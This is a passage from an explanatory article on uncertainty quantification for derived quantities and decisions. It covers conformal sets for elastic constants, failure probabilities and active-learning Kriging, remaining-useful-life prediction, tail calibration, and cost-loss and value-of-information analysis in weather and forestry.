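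However, the new set's coverage can be much higher than necessary. Suppose two energies have normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and someone wants a 90% interval for their difference. The first method in the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed miss rate by the number of outputs so that all the intervals hold at once.

| Method | Half-width for the difference |
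|---|---|
| Two separate intervals with the Bonferroni correction | 3.92 |
| Ellipse for both energies | 0.96 |
| Calibration on the difference itself | 0.74 |

The ellipse is about four times as good as the separate intervals, but it is still 30% wider than needed. With 24 outputs and one derived quantity, it would be 3.5 times as wide as needed.

Fisher and colleagues predicted the energy and all the atomic forces of a crystal, up to 385 numbers. Separate intervals had the right coverage for each number, but they rarely or never contained all the numbers at once unless the allowed miss rate was very low. Ellipsoids contained the complete set at the target rate, but this made them so wide that they covered almost every individual number.

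For silicon's three elastic constants, uncorrected separate intervals fell far short of the target coverage. In the main experiments, the ellipsoids reached the target whether the calculation started from the energies of 24 deformed crystals or the stresses of two. They were also consistently smaller than the Bonferroni sets when the calculation used stresses.

The Bonferroni sets fell short of high coverage targets in the energy version, probably in part because of limited data. With 24 outputs, a 90% target allows each a miss rate of only 0.42%. A guaranteed interval at that level needs at least 239 calibration cases, but the researchers had 100 crystals.

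A third test predicted the energy needed to remove one atom, and every method's intervals covered at least the target share of cases. Calibrating for the derived quantity gave the narrowest intervals, and the Bonferroni intervals were up to 2.3 times as wide. But calibrating for the derived quantity has to be done separately for each one, and repeated if the formula changes from case to case, as it does for elastic constants.

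Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not strictly apply to their derived quantities. To save computing time, they calibrated the energy version on random groups of 24 crystals, but each test case was 24 deformations of a single crystal. The errors in a test case are therefore more alike than those in a calibration case, which tends to make the sets too wide.

Other approximations tend to make the sets too narrow. The reference elastic constants came from a separate quantum-mechanical calculation, in which the atoms settled into slightly different positions and the researchers approximated the slopes differently. Calibration on energies cannot capture these differences. Fisher and colleagues think their good coverage probably reflects a balance between the two effects. When they used a larger crystal or a smaller deformation, coverage fell below the target at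 some or all levels. Anyone using such sets therefore needs to check them against some reference values of the final quantity, as well as of the model's direct outputs.

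## Engineering uses: failure probabilities and remaining life

Engineers often need only the tail of a derived quantity's distribution. A bridge's safety, for example, depends on rare combinations of a weak beam and a heavy load, which barely affect a model's average error or the coverage of its 90% intervals.

### Limit states and failure probability

Engineers describe failure with a limit-state function g, often capacity minus load. The structure fails if g is zero or less, so the failure probability is P(g ≤ 0).

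Suppose beams of a certain design can carry 10 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 tonnes, and the heaviest load each will face averages 7 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 0.6 tonnes. If both are normal and independent, the margin between strength and load has a mean of 3 tonnes and a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 tonne. A beam fails if its margin is below zero, which is three standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of failure is about 0.13%.

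Now suppose the average capacity of 10 tonnes came from a surrogate whose error has a standard deviation of 1 tonne. If that error is independent of the rest, the standard deviation of the margin rises to √2, or about 1.41 tonnes. The predicted margin is still 3 tonnes, but the failure probability rises to about 1.7%, nearly 13 times its previous value.

Leaving out the scatter between individual parts is just as dangerous. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compares 90% intervals for the stress that steel can withstand under repeated loading. Intervals from a bootstrap ensemble, a set of models trained on resampled data, covered only 65% of test samples because they included uncertainty about the mean strength but not the scatter around it. Split conformal intervals covered 92% and were about twice as wide, but even they can't give a failure probability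 on their own.

### One probability or a range

The 1.7% mixes two kinds of uncertainty: the scatter between individual beams, and the surrogate's error, which all beams of this design share. For any given error, the failure probability is:

| Surrogate's error in capacity | True average margin | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 tonnes too high | 1.04 tonnes | 15% |
| none | 3 tonnes | 0.13% |
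| 1.96 tonnes too low | 4.96 tonnes | 0.00004% |

The 95% range therefore runs from 0.00004% to 15%, and 1.7% is the average over all possible errors.

Engineers disagree about how to report uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) states that there is no reason probabilities can't represent it, whether as degrees of belief or for convenience. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) acknowledges that a predictive distribution can confuse people by mixing this uncertainty with random variation, but argues that analysts can use probabilities for both and still keep them separate.

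*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) shows how averaging can lead to a fragile decision. In its example, a coin is either fair or lands on one particular side 99% of the time, and both possibilities seem equally likely. Betting $1 million on that side has an expected gain of $490,000, but if the coin is fair, the bettor has a 50% chance of losing $1 million. For structures, the paper recommends using a conservative value of the failure probability.

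Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, raise the more fundamental objection that worse tracking data can make satellites look safer. Suppose two satellites with a combined radius R are about to pass each other, and the estimate of their separation has a standard deviation S in each direction. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed collision probability is only 1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)), which is 0.5% when S is 10 times R and 0.005% when S is 100 times R.

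Even a low alarm threshold can miss collisions. A NASA team treated collision probabilities above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, 65% when S is 20 times R, and none when S is more than about 34 times R.

Balch and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. The claim that an unknown quantity lies outside a tiny region around its true value is false, but a continuous probability distribution will almost always give that claim a high probability because the region is so small. They would instead move a satellite whenever the uncertainty regions of the two objects overlap.

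These detection rates consider only encounters that end in a collision. A Bayesian could reply that, among all encounters with a computed probability of 0.5%, about 0.5% should end in a collision if the assumed distributions are right. Even so, an operator who wants to catch most collisions can't rely on a fixed threshold. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the false statements matter in practice. For the beam, extra uncertainty raises the failure probability because failure covers every negative margin rather than a small range of outcomes.

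It seems best to report both the average failure probability and its range. Li argues that, with incomplete data, a single number can't properly describe a failure probability. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) found that, with Gaussian process surrogates, computing bounds on the failure probability took about as many simulations as computing a single value. An engineer can also tell from a wide range caused by surrogate error that more simulations would help.

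### Finding where a structure fails

Estimating a failure probability of 0.13% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 74,000 random simulations. At an hour each, they would take more than eight years. A surrogate can reduce the number of simulations to a few hundred, because it only needs to be accurate near the boundary between safety and failure. *AL-SPCE* (2025) points out that a small set of simulations spread evenly over the inputs often misses the critical regions.

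The usual procedure, active-learning Kriging, uses a Gaussian process ("Kriging" is an older name for the method):

1. Draw a million or more sets of inputs, such as loads and material strengths, from their distributions.
2. Run the simulation for a small number of them, often a dozen or so.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the simulated values of g. It gives a mean μ and standard deviation σ for every other set of inputs.
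4. Calculate |μ|/σ for each set and simulate the one with the lowest value, where the sign of g is most doubtful.
5. Refit the Gaussian process, and repeat until few doubtful cases remain.
6. Estimate the failure probability as the share of all sets with a negative μ.

For example, if μ is 0.5 and σ is 1, there is a 31% chance that the surrogate has the sign wrong. If μ is 3, the chance is 0.13%. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of wrong labels. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, stopped active learning when this number was at most 2% of the predicted failures in two consecutive rounds, or when the simulation budget ran out. With 2,500 predicted failures, the limit is 50 expected wrong labels.

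Yeh compared ways of choosing the next simulation. Pool selection picks the most doubtful set of inputs from the existing sample, as in step 4. The alternatives use an optimiser to search the whole input space for inputs that are both doubtful and probable. One test was a 23-bar truss that fails if it sags more than 12 cm at midspan, with a failure probability of 0.152%. Another was an artificial problem with 100 inputs and four separate failure regions. The table gives medians over 20 runs.

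| Problem | Choice of next simulation | Simulations | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truss, 10 inputs | pool selection | 200 | 1.1% |
| Truss, 10 inputs | gradient-based search | 200 | 7.6% |
| Truss, 10 inputs | evolutionary search | 200 | 69% |
| Four regions, 100 inputs | pool selection | 688 | 1.0% |
| Four regions, 100 inputs | gradient-based search | 1,100 | 6.2% |

For the truss, 200 random simulations would have produced 0.3 failures on average, and reaching a standard error of 1% would have taken about 6.6 million simulations. But every truss run used its whole budget without meeting the stopping rule, so an engineer would have had no formal sign that the error was so small.

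The evolutionary search's estimate was only 31% of the true failure probability. The search placed its simulations close to the most likely failure point, and the surrogate labelled much of the remaining failure region as safe. Follow-up tests supported this explanation, although Yeh designed them after noticing the pattern.

### Stopping before the surrogate has found every failure region

Suppose a column fails if a standard normal load u exceeds 3 in either direction, so its margin is 3 − |u|. If the early simulations all use positive loads, the surrogate may learn that the margin is 3 − u and apply this formula to negative loads too. At u = −3 it then predicts a margin of 6, where the true margin is 0. If its predicted uncertainty there is also small, the procedure never runs a simulation with a negative load, and the estimated failure probability is 0.13%, half the true value.

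Yeh measured how often this happens in 1,660 runs on problems with four failure regions. In 198 of them, the surrogate gave at least one region less than half its true probability, and all 198 underestimated the total failure probability. Most of these runs exhausted their budgets, so the user has some warning. But 17 met the stopping rule with totals 11% to 62% too low. These made up 3.5% of all the runs that met the rule.

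The rule fails because it relies on the surrogate's own standard deviations, so it can't detect a region that the surrogate labels as safe with high confidence. Pool selection doesn't prevent this, since 13 of the 17 runs used pool methods.

Stopping very early can be worse, because an engineer may conclude that the structure cannot fail. In tests of another method, *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) reports that the estimated failure probability stayed at zero until the surrogate had about 65 simulations for a problem with 10 inputs, and 245 for one with 30.

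Yeh recommends combining pool selection with checks that the simulations cover the input space, but did not test such checks on systems with unknown failure modes. Engineers who know the possible failure modes can start with a few simulations of each.

### Remaining useful life

Many parts wear out gradually, so engineers predict their remaining useful life, which is the time or number of cycles before a part no longer meets a requirement. The part may fail in service if the prediction is too long, while the owner discards a part that still works if it is too short.

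Suppose the remaining life of a pump is normally distributed with a mean of 100 days and a standard deviation of 20. If the owner plans to replace it after 100 days, it has a 50% chance of failing first. To limit that risk to 1%, the owner has to replace it after 53 days, which wastes about 47 days of life on average. With a standard deviation of 5 days, the owner could wait 88 days at the same 1% risk and waste about 12.

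Prediction intervals for remaining life should narrow as a part ages. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) explains that damage usually becomes easier to see near the end of life, and describes measures that account for this. The α–λ measure checks whether a prediction falls within a band around the true remaining life that shrinks as that life runs out. With a band of ±20%, the allowed error is 20 cycles when 100 remain and 2 cycles when 10 remain. For a predictive distribution, enough of the probability must fall inside the band.

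Nemani and colleagues also compared methods on 169 lithium-ion battery cells. They used data from each cell's first 100 cycles to predict how many cycles it would last before its capacity fell to 80% of the nominal value. The training set had 41 cells, the first test set had 43, and the third had 45 that behaved quite differently from the training cells. The table also includes a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated and observed coverage, and lower is better in every column.

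| Method | Typical error, first set | Typical error, third set | Log score, first set | Log score, third set | Calibration error, first set | Calibration error, third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 137 cycles | 184 cycles | 5.4 | 5.7 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 150 cycles | 195 cycles | 14.3 | 9.2 | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Network with Gaussian process layer | 148 cycles | 259 cycles | 5.7 | 5.9 | 21.5% | 9.3% |
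| Gaussian process | 141 cycles | 407 cycles | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.9% | 8.0% |

The plain Gaussian process had the lowest calibration error on the third set but by far the largest prediction errors. Its wide distributions represented its uncertainty fairly well but were not very useful. The ensemble had the best log score on both sets. Dropout was overconfident, while the ensemble and the network with a Gaussian process layer were underconfident. Nemani and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable for safety, although it means replacing parts earlier, as with the pump.

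Their second comparison used simulated turbofan engines, six for training and three for testing. The ensemble again had the best log scores, and its typical errors were 5 to 9 flight cycles, compared with 8 to 12 for dropout. But all three methods tended to be overconfident, especially on one engine. On another engine, the ensemble had the worst calibration error. Three test engines are too few to rank the methods on calibration.

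Newer work reports better coverage. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) used a Gaussian process whose 95% intervals narrowed towards the end of life and covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of test cases in three scenarios. The paper concludes that the intervals are accurate at each stage of life, but overall coverage can't show this. Coverage could still fall short near the end of life, when the owner has to decide about replacement.

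The paper suggests removing a compressor when the lower end of the interval reaches a safety limit. If the interval is calibrated at that age, the chance that the true remaining life is below the limit is about 2.5%. Checking this calibration requires measuring coverage by age, separately for each end of the interval, on compressors not used to train the model.

### What nuclear engineers ask for

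The nuclear industry has to convince a regulator that its calculations are sound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2026) reviews what machine-learning models would need to be credible for this purpose. One of its six authors works at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The review finds that most nuclear studies that used a learned surrogate to quantify a physical model's uncertainty ignored the surrogate's own error, especially when the surrogate was a neural network. In the beam example, ignoring this error lowers the estimated failure probability from 1.7% to 0.13%.

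Wu and colleagues call for a framework that covers verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. For physics codes, verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match reality. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so the framework also has to cover how engineers select and divide those data. Wu and colleagues add four requirements:

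- **Explainability:** engineers can explain the model's results, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms.
- **Interpretability:** the model respects known structure, such as a quantity that can only rise with temperature.
- **Reproducibility:** others can repeat the whole process, from preparing the data to deploying the model.
- **Applicability:** there is a way to judge whether the model is suitable for new conditions, such as a new reactor design.

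They want uncertainty bands that have the stated coverage, are no wider than necessary, and widen outside the training data. The last property matters in their example, the South African research reactor SAFARI-1, because past measurements of neutron flux cover only about 100 mm of the control rods' 600 mm range. Three kinds of network predicted the flux well, but the ensemble gave the narrowest bands and dropout the widest. The comparison relies on plots for a few core positions, which can't show which width is right.

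The framework is still tentative, and Wu and colleagues say its quantitative measures are under development. Developers can therefore learn from the review what kinds of evidence to collect, but not how much is enough. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a subcommittee working on standards, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency is running an international benchmark, with uncertainty quantification planned as a major task in its second phase.

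### Checking one-in-a-million probabilities

Good coverage on a test set is almost no evidence about very rare failures. Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, but the true distribution has heavier tails (a Student-t with five degrees of freedom). The probabilities are:

| Outcome | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the 90% interval | 90% | 91.3% |
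| Inside the 95% interval | 95% | 94.7% |
| More than 3 standard deviations below the mean | 0.13% | 0.59% |
| More than 4.75 standard deviations below the mean | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

The model would probably pass a coverage check with 1,000 test cases. But an event with a predicted probability of 1 in a million has a true probability of about 1 in 1,200.

Confirming a very small failure probability by direct testing takes many trials. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure give a limit of about 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

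Tests designed for tails can help to some extent. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a forecaster can have a flat PIT histogram and still be unreliable for extremes. It checks separately whether outcomes cross a high threshold as often as predicted, and whether they exceed it by the predicted amounts. In the example, the model predicts that about one of 1,000 cases will fall more than 3 standard deviations below the mean, but about six actually will, which might be enough to reveal the error. However, the test needs some observed outcomes beyond the threshold, so assessing rarer outcomes still depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

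Engineers can test the surrogate more thoroughly than the overall failure probability, because a simulation takes no longer with extreme inputs than with ordinary ones. They can run simulations near the predicted failure boundary and check the surrogate against the results. Choosing inputs near failure also makes rare probabilities easier to calculate. For a 56-bar truss with a failure probability of about 1 in 20 million, Yeh drew a million sets of inputs around the most likely failure point and weighted them to correct for this choice. With every set labelled correctly, the standard error was 0.24% of the estimate, whereas a million ordinary draws would contain 0.05 failures on average.

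That precision applies only to the calculation. The most likely combination of loads and material properties that would make this truss fail is more than five standard deviations from average conditions, and the result assumes that their distributions are correct that far out.

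## Choosing an action from a predictive distribution

An engineer who knows that a beam has a 1.7% chance of failing still has to decide whether to strengthen it. Suppose strengthening costs €1,000 and removes the risk, and a failure would cost €100,000. Leaving the beam alone then costs €1,700 on average, so strengthening is cheaper. An engineer who ignored the surrogate's error and calculated a failure probability of 0.13% would expect to lose only €130 and would leave the beam alone.

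Both engineers follow the same rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If c(a, y) is the cost of taking action a when the outcome is y, then:

best action = the a that minimises E[c(a, Y)], where Y has the predictive distribution

With an ensemble, the user calculates the loss from each action under every member's prediction, averages over the members and picks the action with the lowest average loss. The grid operator's 90% quantile comes from the same rule, applied to a continuous range of actions. The loss can include more than direct payments. For example, a farmer who would go bankrupt after one failed harvest can assign that failure a loss well above the value of the crop.

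### When protection is worth its cost

Suppose a farmer has a predictive distribution for tonight's lowest temperature that is normal, with a mean of 2°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. The point forecast is 2°C, which means no frost, but there is a 25% chance of a temperature below zero. Covering the plants costs €2,000 whether or not there is a frost, and a frost would destroy €10,000 of uncovered plants. Leaving them uncovered therefore costs 0.25 × €10,000 = €2,500 on average, so the farmer should cover them even though frost is unlikely.

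In general, let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of protection and L the loss that protection would avoid. Protecting costs C, and not protecting costs pL on average. Any loss that protection can't prevent adds the same amount to both. Protection is therefore worthwhile when pL > C, or:

p > C/L

This cost–loss threshold is 20% for the farmer. A neighbour with hardier plants, who would lose only €5,000, has a threshold of 40% and should do nothing on the same night. A frost warning issued at any fixed probability would be wrong for one of them on some nights, but each can compare the forecast probability with their own threshold.

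### Scoring a forecast by the cost of its decisions

A predictive distribution also tells the farmer what cost to expect from the chosen action. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, evaluate weather forecasts by decision calibration, which means that the expected cost matches the cost the user then incurs. The difference between the two is the cost gap. The table shows how wrong probabilities affect the farmer, in thousands of euros per night:

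| Stated chance of frost | True chance | Action | Expected cost | Actual average cost | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | protect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 25% | do nothing | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 25% | protect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 5% | protect | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

A stated chance of 40% is harmless to this farmer when the true chance is 25%, because both lead to the same action. When the true chance is 5%, the cost gap is still zero, but the farmer wastes €1,500 a night. An evaluation therefore has to measure the actual cost as well as the gap.

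The actual cost is a proper score. For a predictive distribution F and an outcome y, it is:

S(F, y) = c(best action under F, y)

If outcomes come from a distribution G, the best action under G has the lowest expected loss by definition, so the action chosen under any other distribution F can't do better on average. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) notes that this follows almost immediately from how the user picks the action. The farmer's score is not strictly proper, since every stated chance above 20% gets the same score.

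Conversely, according to Raeth and Ludwig, every proper score corresponds to some cost function. To find the one for the CRPS, we can start with one temperature threshold and a group of users who each have an avoidable loss of 1, with protection costs C spread evenly between 0 and 1. If frost occurs after a forecast of p, the users with C above p have not protected, and each pays 1 − C more than necessary, which adds up to (1 − p)²/2 over the group. If no frost occurs, the users with C below p have each wasted C, which adds up to p²/2. In both cases the total is half the squared error of the probability, and the CRPS adds up these squared errors over all thresholds.

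The CRPS gives equal weight to every threshold and every cost–loss ratio, while a farmer cares about only one of each. The true distribution is the best forecast for all of them, but Shahroudi and colleagues point out that which of two imperfect forecasts is better can depend on the task.

### Two weather ensembles and three decisions

Raeth and Ludwig tested how much this matters in practice by comparing ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, with ArchesWeatherGen, a learned diffusion model. They used 50 members from each, with forecasts for 2021 up to 15 days ahead, on a grid with points about 165 km apart north to south.

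In the frost task, plants die at or below a threshold temperature between −4 and 4°C and are unharmed at 3°C or more above it. Damage falls steadily in between. The penalty is up to 10r for a missed frost and up to 10(1 − r) for unnecessary protection, where r is between 0 and 1. The best rule is to protect the crop when the expected share lost exceeds 1 − r. With r = 0.8, this cutoff is 20%, the same as for the farmer above. The heat task has the same form, but the thresholds are between 30 and 38°C and the decision is whether to protect vulnerable people.

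In the wind task, the owner of an offshore wind farm either promises to deliver between 10% and 100% of the farm's capacity or switches the turbines off. The owner earns more by promising more, but must buy any shortfall at a penalty price.

The two models had similar CRPS for temperature and wind speed at most lead times. The costs sometimes differed much more:

| Task | Days ahead | Actual cost, learned model against ENS | Cost gap, learned model against ENS |
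|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low thresholds | 15 | up to 15% lower | up to 19% smaller |
| Frost, high thresholds | 15 | up to 11% higher | up to 15% larger |
| Heat, high thresholds | 10 | up to 9% lower | up to 18% smaller |
| Wind power | 1 to 15 | slightly lower | small differences in both directions |

A grower of hardy plants would therefore do better with the learned model, and a grower of delicate plants with ENS. The frost differences remained when both kinds of mistake were weighted equally, and the PIT histograms showed no systematic bias at 10 to 15 days, so Raeth and Ludwig conclude that bias is probably not the main cause. In the heat task, the ranking also varied by region, with the learned model doing better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

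The wind results were closer, probably because choosing among 11 actions depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as the CRPS does. However, a small cost gap can be misleading. In this task, switching off often had the lowest expected cost at long lead times and high penalties, and since that cost is fixed, the gap was zero.

The actual costs are better evidence than the gaps for another reason. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged its size, which can favour overconfident forecasts. Suppose the chance of frost is 25%, and a user with a threshold of 50% does nothing and would lose 10 if frost occurred. A forecast of 25% gives an expected cost of 2.5, which differs from the actual cost of 0 or 10 by 3.75 on average. A forecast of 0% gives an average difference of only 2.5. The learned model was more overconfident for temperature, so this measure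 may have favoured it. The actual costs do not have this flaw, and they showed a similar pattern across thresholds.

Raeth and Ludwig constructed the cost functions because they could not find any weather-related decision already written down as one. The 15% and 11% are the largest differences across many invented users in one year. They are also for forecasts 15 days ahead, and a farmer rarely has to decide that early whether to cover plants. Each model was also scored against its own reference data, which may account for part of the difference near a threshold. The study shows that models with similar CRPS can lead to different costs, but it does not show how much a real farmer would save.

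### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

If the cost function is known, a modeller can use it as the training loss. This approach, called decision-focused learning, runs each prediction through the decision rule and adjusts the network to reduce the resulting cost. A small change in a predicted probability usually leaves the action unchanged, so modellers often replace the decision rule with a smoothed version during training.

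The gain comes from models that are too simple to get everything right. Suppose three kinds of field are equally common and have a 5%, 30% and 80% chance of frost, but the model can only sort fields into two groups. Training on squared error puts the first two kinds together, with a predicted chance of 17.5%. Training on the farmer's costs puts the last two together, at 55%. The average costs per field, in thousands of euros, are:

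| Model | Farmer (protection 2, loss 10) | Another grower (protection 5, loss 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Trained on the farmer's costs | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| All three probabilities correct | 1.50 | 2.83 |

Decision-focused training cuts the farmer's costs by 18%, but the other grower would pay 24% more with this model than with the ordinary one. The model would also need retraining if the farmer's own costs changed. A model flexible enough to learn all three probabilities would suit both growers, and training it on costs would bring no further benefit.

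Shahroudi and colleagues make the same objection for weather forecasting, where developers can't anticipate every use of a model. They propose changing the evaluation and keeping the model as it is. Their method learns how much weight a score such as the CRPS should give to each part of the outcome range, so that the score's results match those of the user's task. The weighted score is useful when the task itself is slow to run. A modeller could also use it as a training loss, although the model would then depend on the task again.

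### When the mix of conditions changes

A forecast can pass a decision check simply because its errors in different conditions cancel out. Suppose a controller's loss is 0.1 higher than expected at high speed and 0.1 lower at low speed. If both speeds are equally common, the average difference between actual and expected loss is zero. If high speeds become four times as common as low ones, the average difference rises to 0.06, even though the forecast and controller are the same.

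*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) studied this problem in a simulation where a controller steers an object towards a target in uncertain wind. The controller receives a probability for one of two wind conditions and commits to a plan of six moves. Each of the 240 starting situations combines a position, a speed and a forecast signal.

Preciado constructed an error that passes the usual checks, with probabilities calibrated within each of five forecast groups and an average cost gap of zero. Making fast starts up to 1.8 times as common produced a gap of 0.049. The remedy is to check in advance whether the errors are related to the features whose frequency might change. Three additional checks ruled out any gap from shifts in position, speed and signal together, and the best two reduced the largest possible gap by about 81%.

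These checks cover covariate shift, but they do not help if the wind itself starts to behave differently in a given situation.

In a second experiment, the error arose without being deliberately constructed. Preciado trained a simple forecaster on 20,000 simulated cases but left out position and speed, which affect the probability in this simulation. The forecaster's probabilities were well calibrated on average, with a typical error of about half a percentage point, but its plans cost 4% more than expected. He then fitted two corrections to the same 10,000 new cases, each with ten adjustable terms. One used the sensitivity of the controller's costs to the forecast, and the other was generic, based on position, speed and signal.

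| Forecast | Average cost | Actual minus expected cost | Chance of passing the position limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.020 | 0.123 | 6.2% |
| Decision-based correction | 2.942 | −0.009 | 5.4% |
| Generic correction | 2.922 | −0.010 | 6.1% |
| True probabilities | 2.919 | 0 | 5.7% |

The generic correction cut costs by 3.2% and the decision-based one by 2.6%, out of a possible 3.3%. When Preciado repeated the fitting on 200 new datasets, the generic correction did better every time. The simulation favoured it somewhat, because the correction's terms included the same combinations of position, speed and signal that generated the true probabilities. Still, a modeller who suspects that a forecast ignores relevant inputs should probably try adding them before designing a correction around one decision.

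Both corrections improved the decisions but slightly increased the average calibration error of the probabilities. Minimising expected cost controls only the risks included in the cost function, and this cost function did not include the position limit. The last column shows that the correction with the lower cost exceeded the limit more often.

### A forest plan and the value of information

Ulvdal, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling stochastic programming for improved forest planning under uncertainty*, applied the expected-cost rule to 23,952 hectares of forest in northern Sweden. The owner wants to maximize the present value of income over 100 years while following legal and conservation rules and not letting the harvest from final fellings decline. Planners usually treat the recorded height, age and volume of each stand as exact. The researchers instead generated 100 versions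 of the forest, with errors like those they had found by comparing such records with field surveys.

They made one plan from the recorded values and another that maximised the average result over all the versions, including the original. Then they compared the two plans across these versions:

| | Plan from single values | Plan from all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Present value, SEK per hectare | 15,977 | 16,071 |
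| Penalty for declining harvests, SEK per hectare | 303 | 6 |
| Computing time | 8 seconds | 1,452 seconds |

Present value rose by only 0.6%, or about SEK 2.3 million for the whole forest. The full objective, which also subtracts penalties for breaking the rules, improved by 4.8%. Most of that improvement came from steadier harvests, so its size depends on how heavily the owner penalises a decline. The comparison also favoured the second plan, because the researchers scored it on the same versions they had used to make it. They also assumed that the records were right on average, so the results do not cover systematic errors in the inventory.

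The second plan makes better use of the existing data. An owner could also pay for better data, and the value of information is the most that this would be worth. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* gives the standard formula for removing all uncertainty, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If u(a, θ) is the benefit of action a when the unknown state is θ, then:

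EVPI = E[max over a of u(a, θ)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

The first term is the average benefit if the owner learns θ before choosing. The second is the benefit of the best choice made without knowing θ.

In a hypothetical example, a forest owner can earn SEK 100,000 per hectare by felling a stand now. Waiting ten years has a present value of SEK 120,000 per hectare if the soil is productive and SEK 90,000 if it is poor, and both are equally likely. Without more information, the owner should wait, for an expected SEK 105,000. An owner who knew the soil type would wait on productive soil and fell now on poor soil, for an average of SEK 110,000. Perfect information is therefore worth SEK 5,000 per hectare, and the owner should not pay more than that for a soil survey.

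If waiting were worth SEK 105,000 on poor soil, the owner should wait in either case. The information would then be worth nothing, although the stand's value would still be uncertain by SEK 15,000. *Weighing the unknowns*, which applies the method to controlling invasive species, also concludes that further learning is unnecessary if it would not improve the outcome. In forestry, measurements are therefore most useful in stands near harvest age, where the decision is in doubt.

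More precise data can add little value to a decision. Kangas, Gobakken and colleagues (2018) found in *Value of airborne laser scanning and digital aerial photogrammetry data* that laser scanning and aerial photographs were almost equally valuable for scheduling harvests, although the laser data were more precise. Large underestimates of timber volume harmed the forest owner most, because they lead to missed opportunities to harvest.

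*Advancing tree species composition prediction in boreal forests with remote sensing* (2025), a thesis, found that uncertainty about site productivity affected estimated forest value more than uncertainty about tree species did. Calibrating both predictions reduced the errors in value. Productivity's larger effect is a good reason to look at it first, but a new survey is worth its cost only if it would change when or how the owner harvests, however much it improves the estimate of value.

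An imperfect forecast also has value. Without a nightly forecast, the farmer faces a 25% chance of frost every night and should always protect, at a cost of €2,000 a night. A perfect forecast would reduce the average cost to €500, because only a quarter of nights would need protection. If a calibrated forecast instead gives a 5% chance of frost on half the nights and a 45% chance on the other half, the farmer protects only on the riskier nights. The average cost, including frost losses, is then €1,250 a night, so the forecast is worth €750 a night, half as much as a perfect one.

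### Do people decide better when they see probabilities?

All these calculations assume that the user picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people come closer to doing so when they see probabilities, usually by giving them a weather forecast and asking whether they would pay for protection. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) found that people do, and that forecast errors then harmed their decisions less. Later experiments also found that non-experts made better decisions when forecasts included numerical uncertainty, and trusted those forecasts more.

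One likely reason is that people given a forecast of 2°C have to guess the chance of frost, while people told the chance is 25% can weigh it against the costs. But these experiments mostly use invented situations in which the researchers state the costs. A real farmer may not know the avoidable loss to within a factor of two, which makes a precise probability less useful.

Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, notes that it was unclear whether all users can benefit equally from probabilities, and examined how cognitive and demographic differences might matter. People also infer different amounts of uncertainty from different displays of the same forecast, but in one comparison of such displays, this did not consistently change their decisions. Experts made more economically rational choices than non-experts.

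Professional users also want simple displays. Ulvdal and colleagues showed their method to planners from four organisations that own 31% of Sweden's productive forest. The planners preferred an average with a range to a single number, and thought it would help them explain to managers how reliable a plan was. But they had trouble seeing how the two kinds of plan were related, and expected managers to find it harder. Some also suspected that financial markets would prefer figures without uncertainty.
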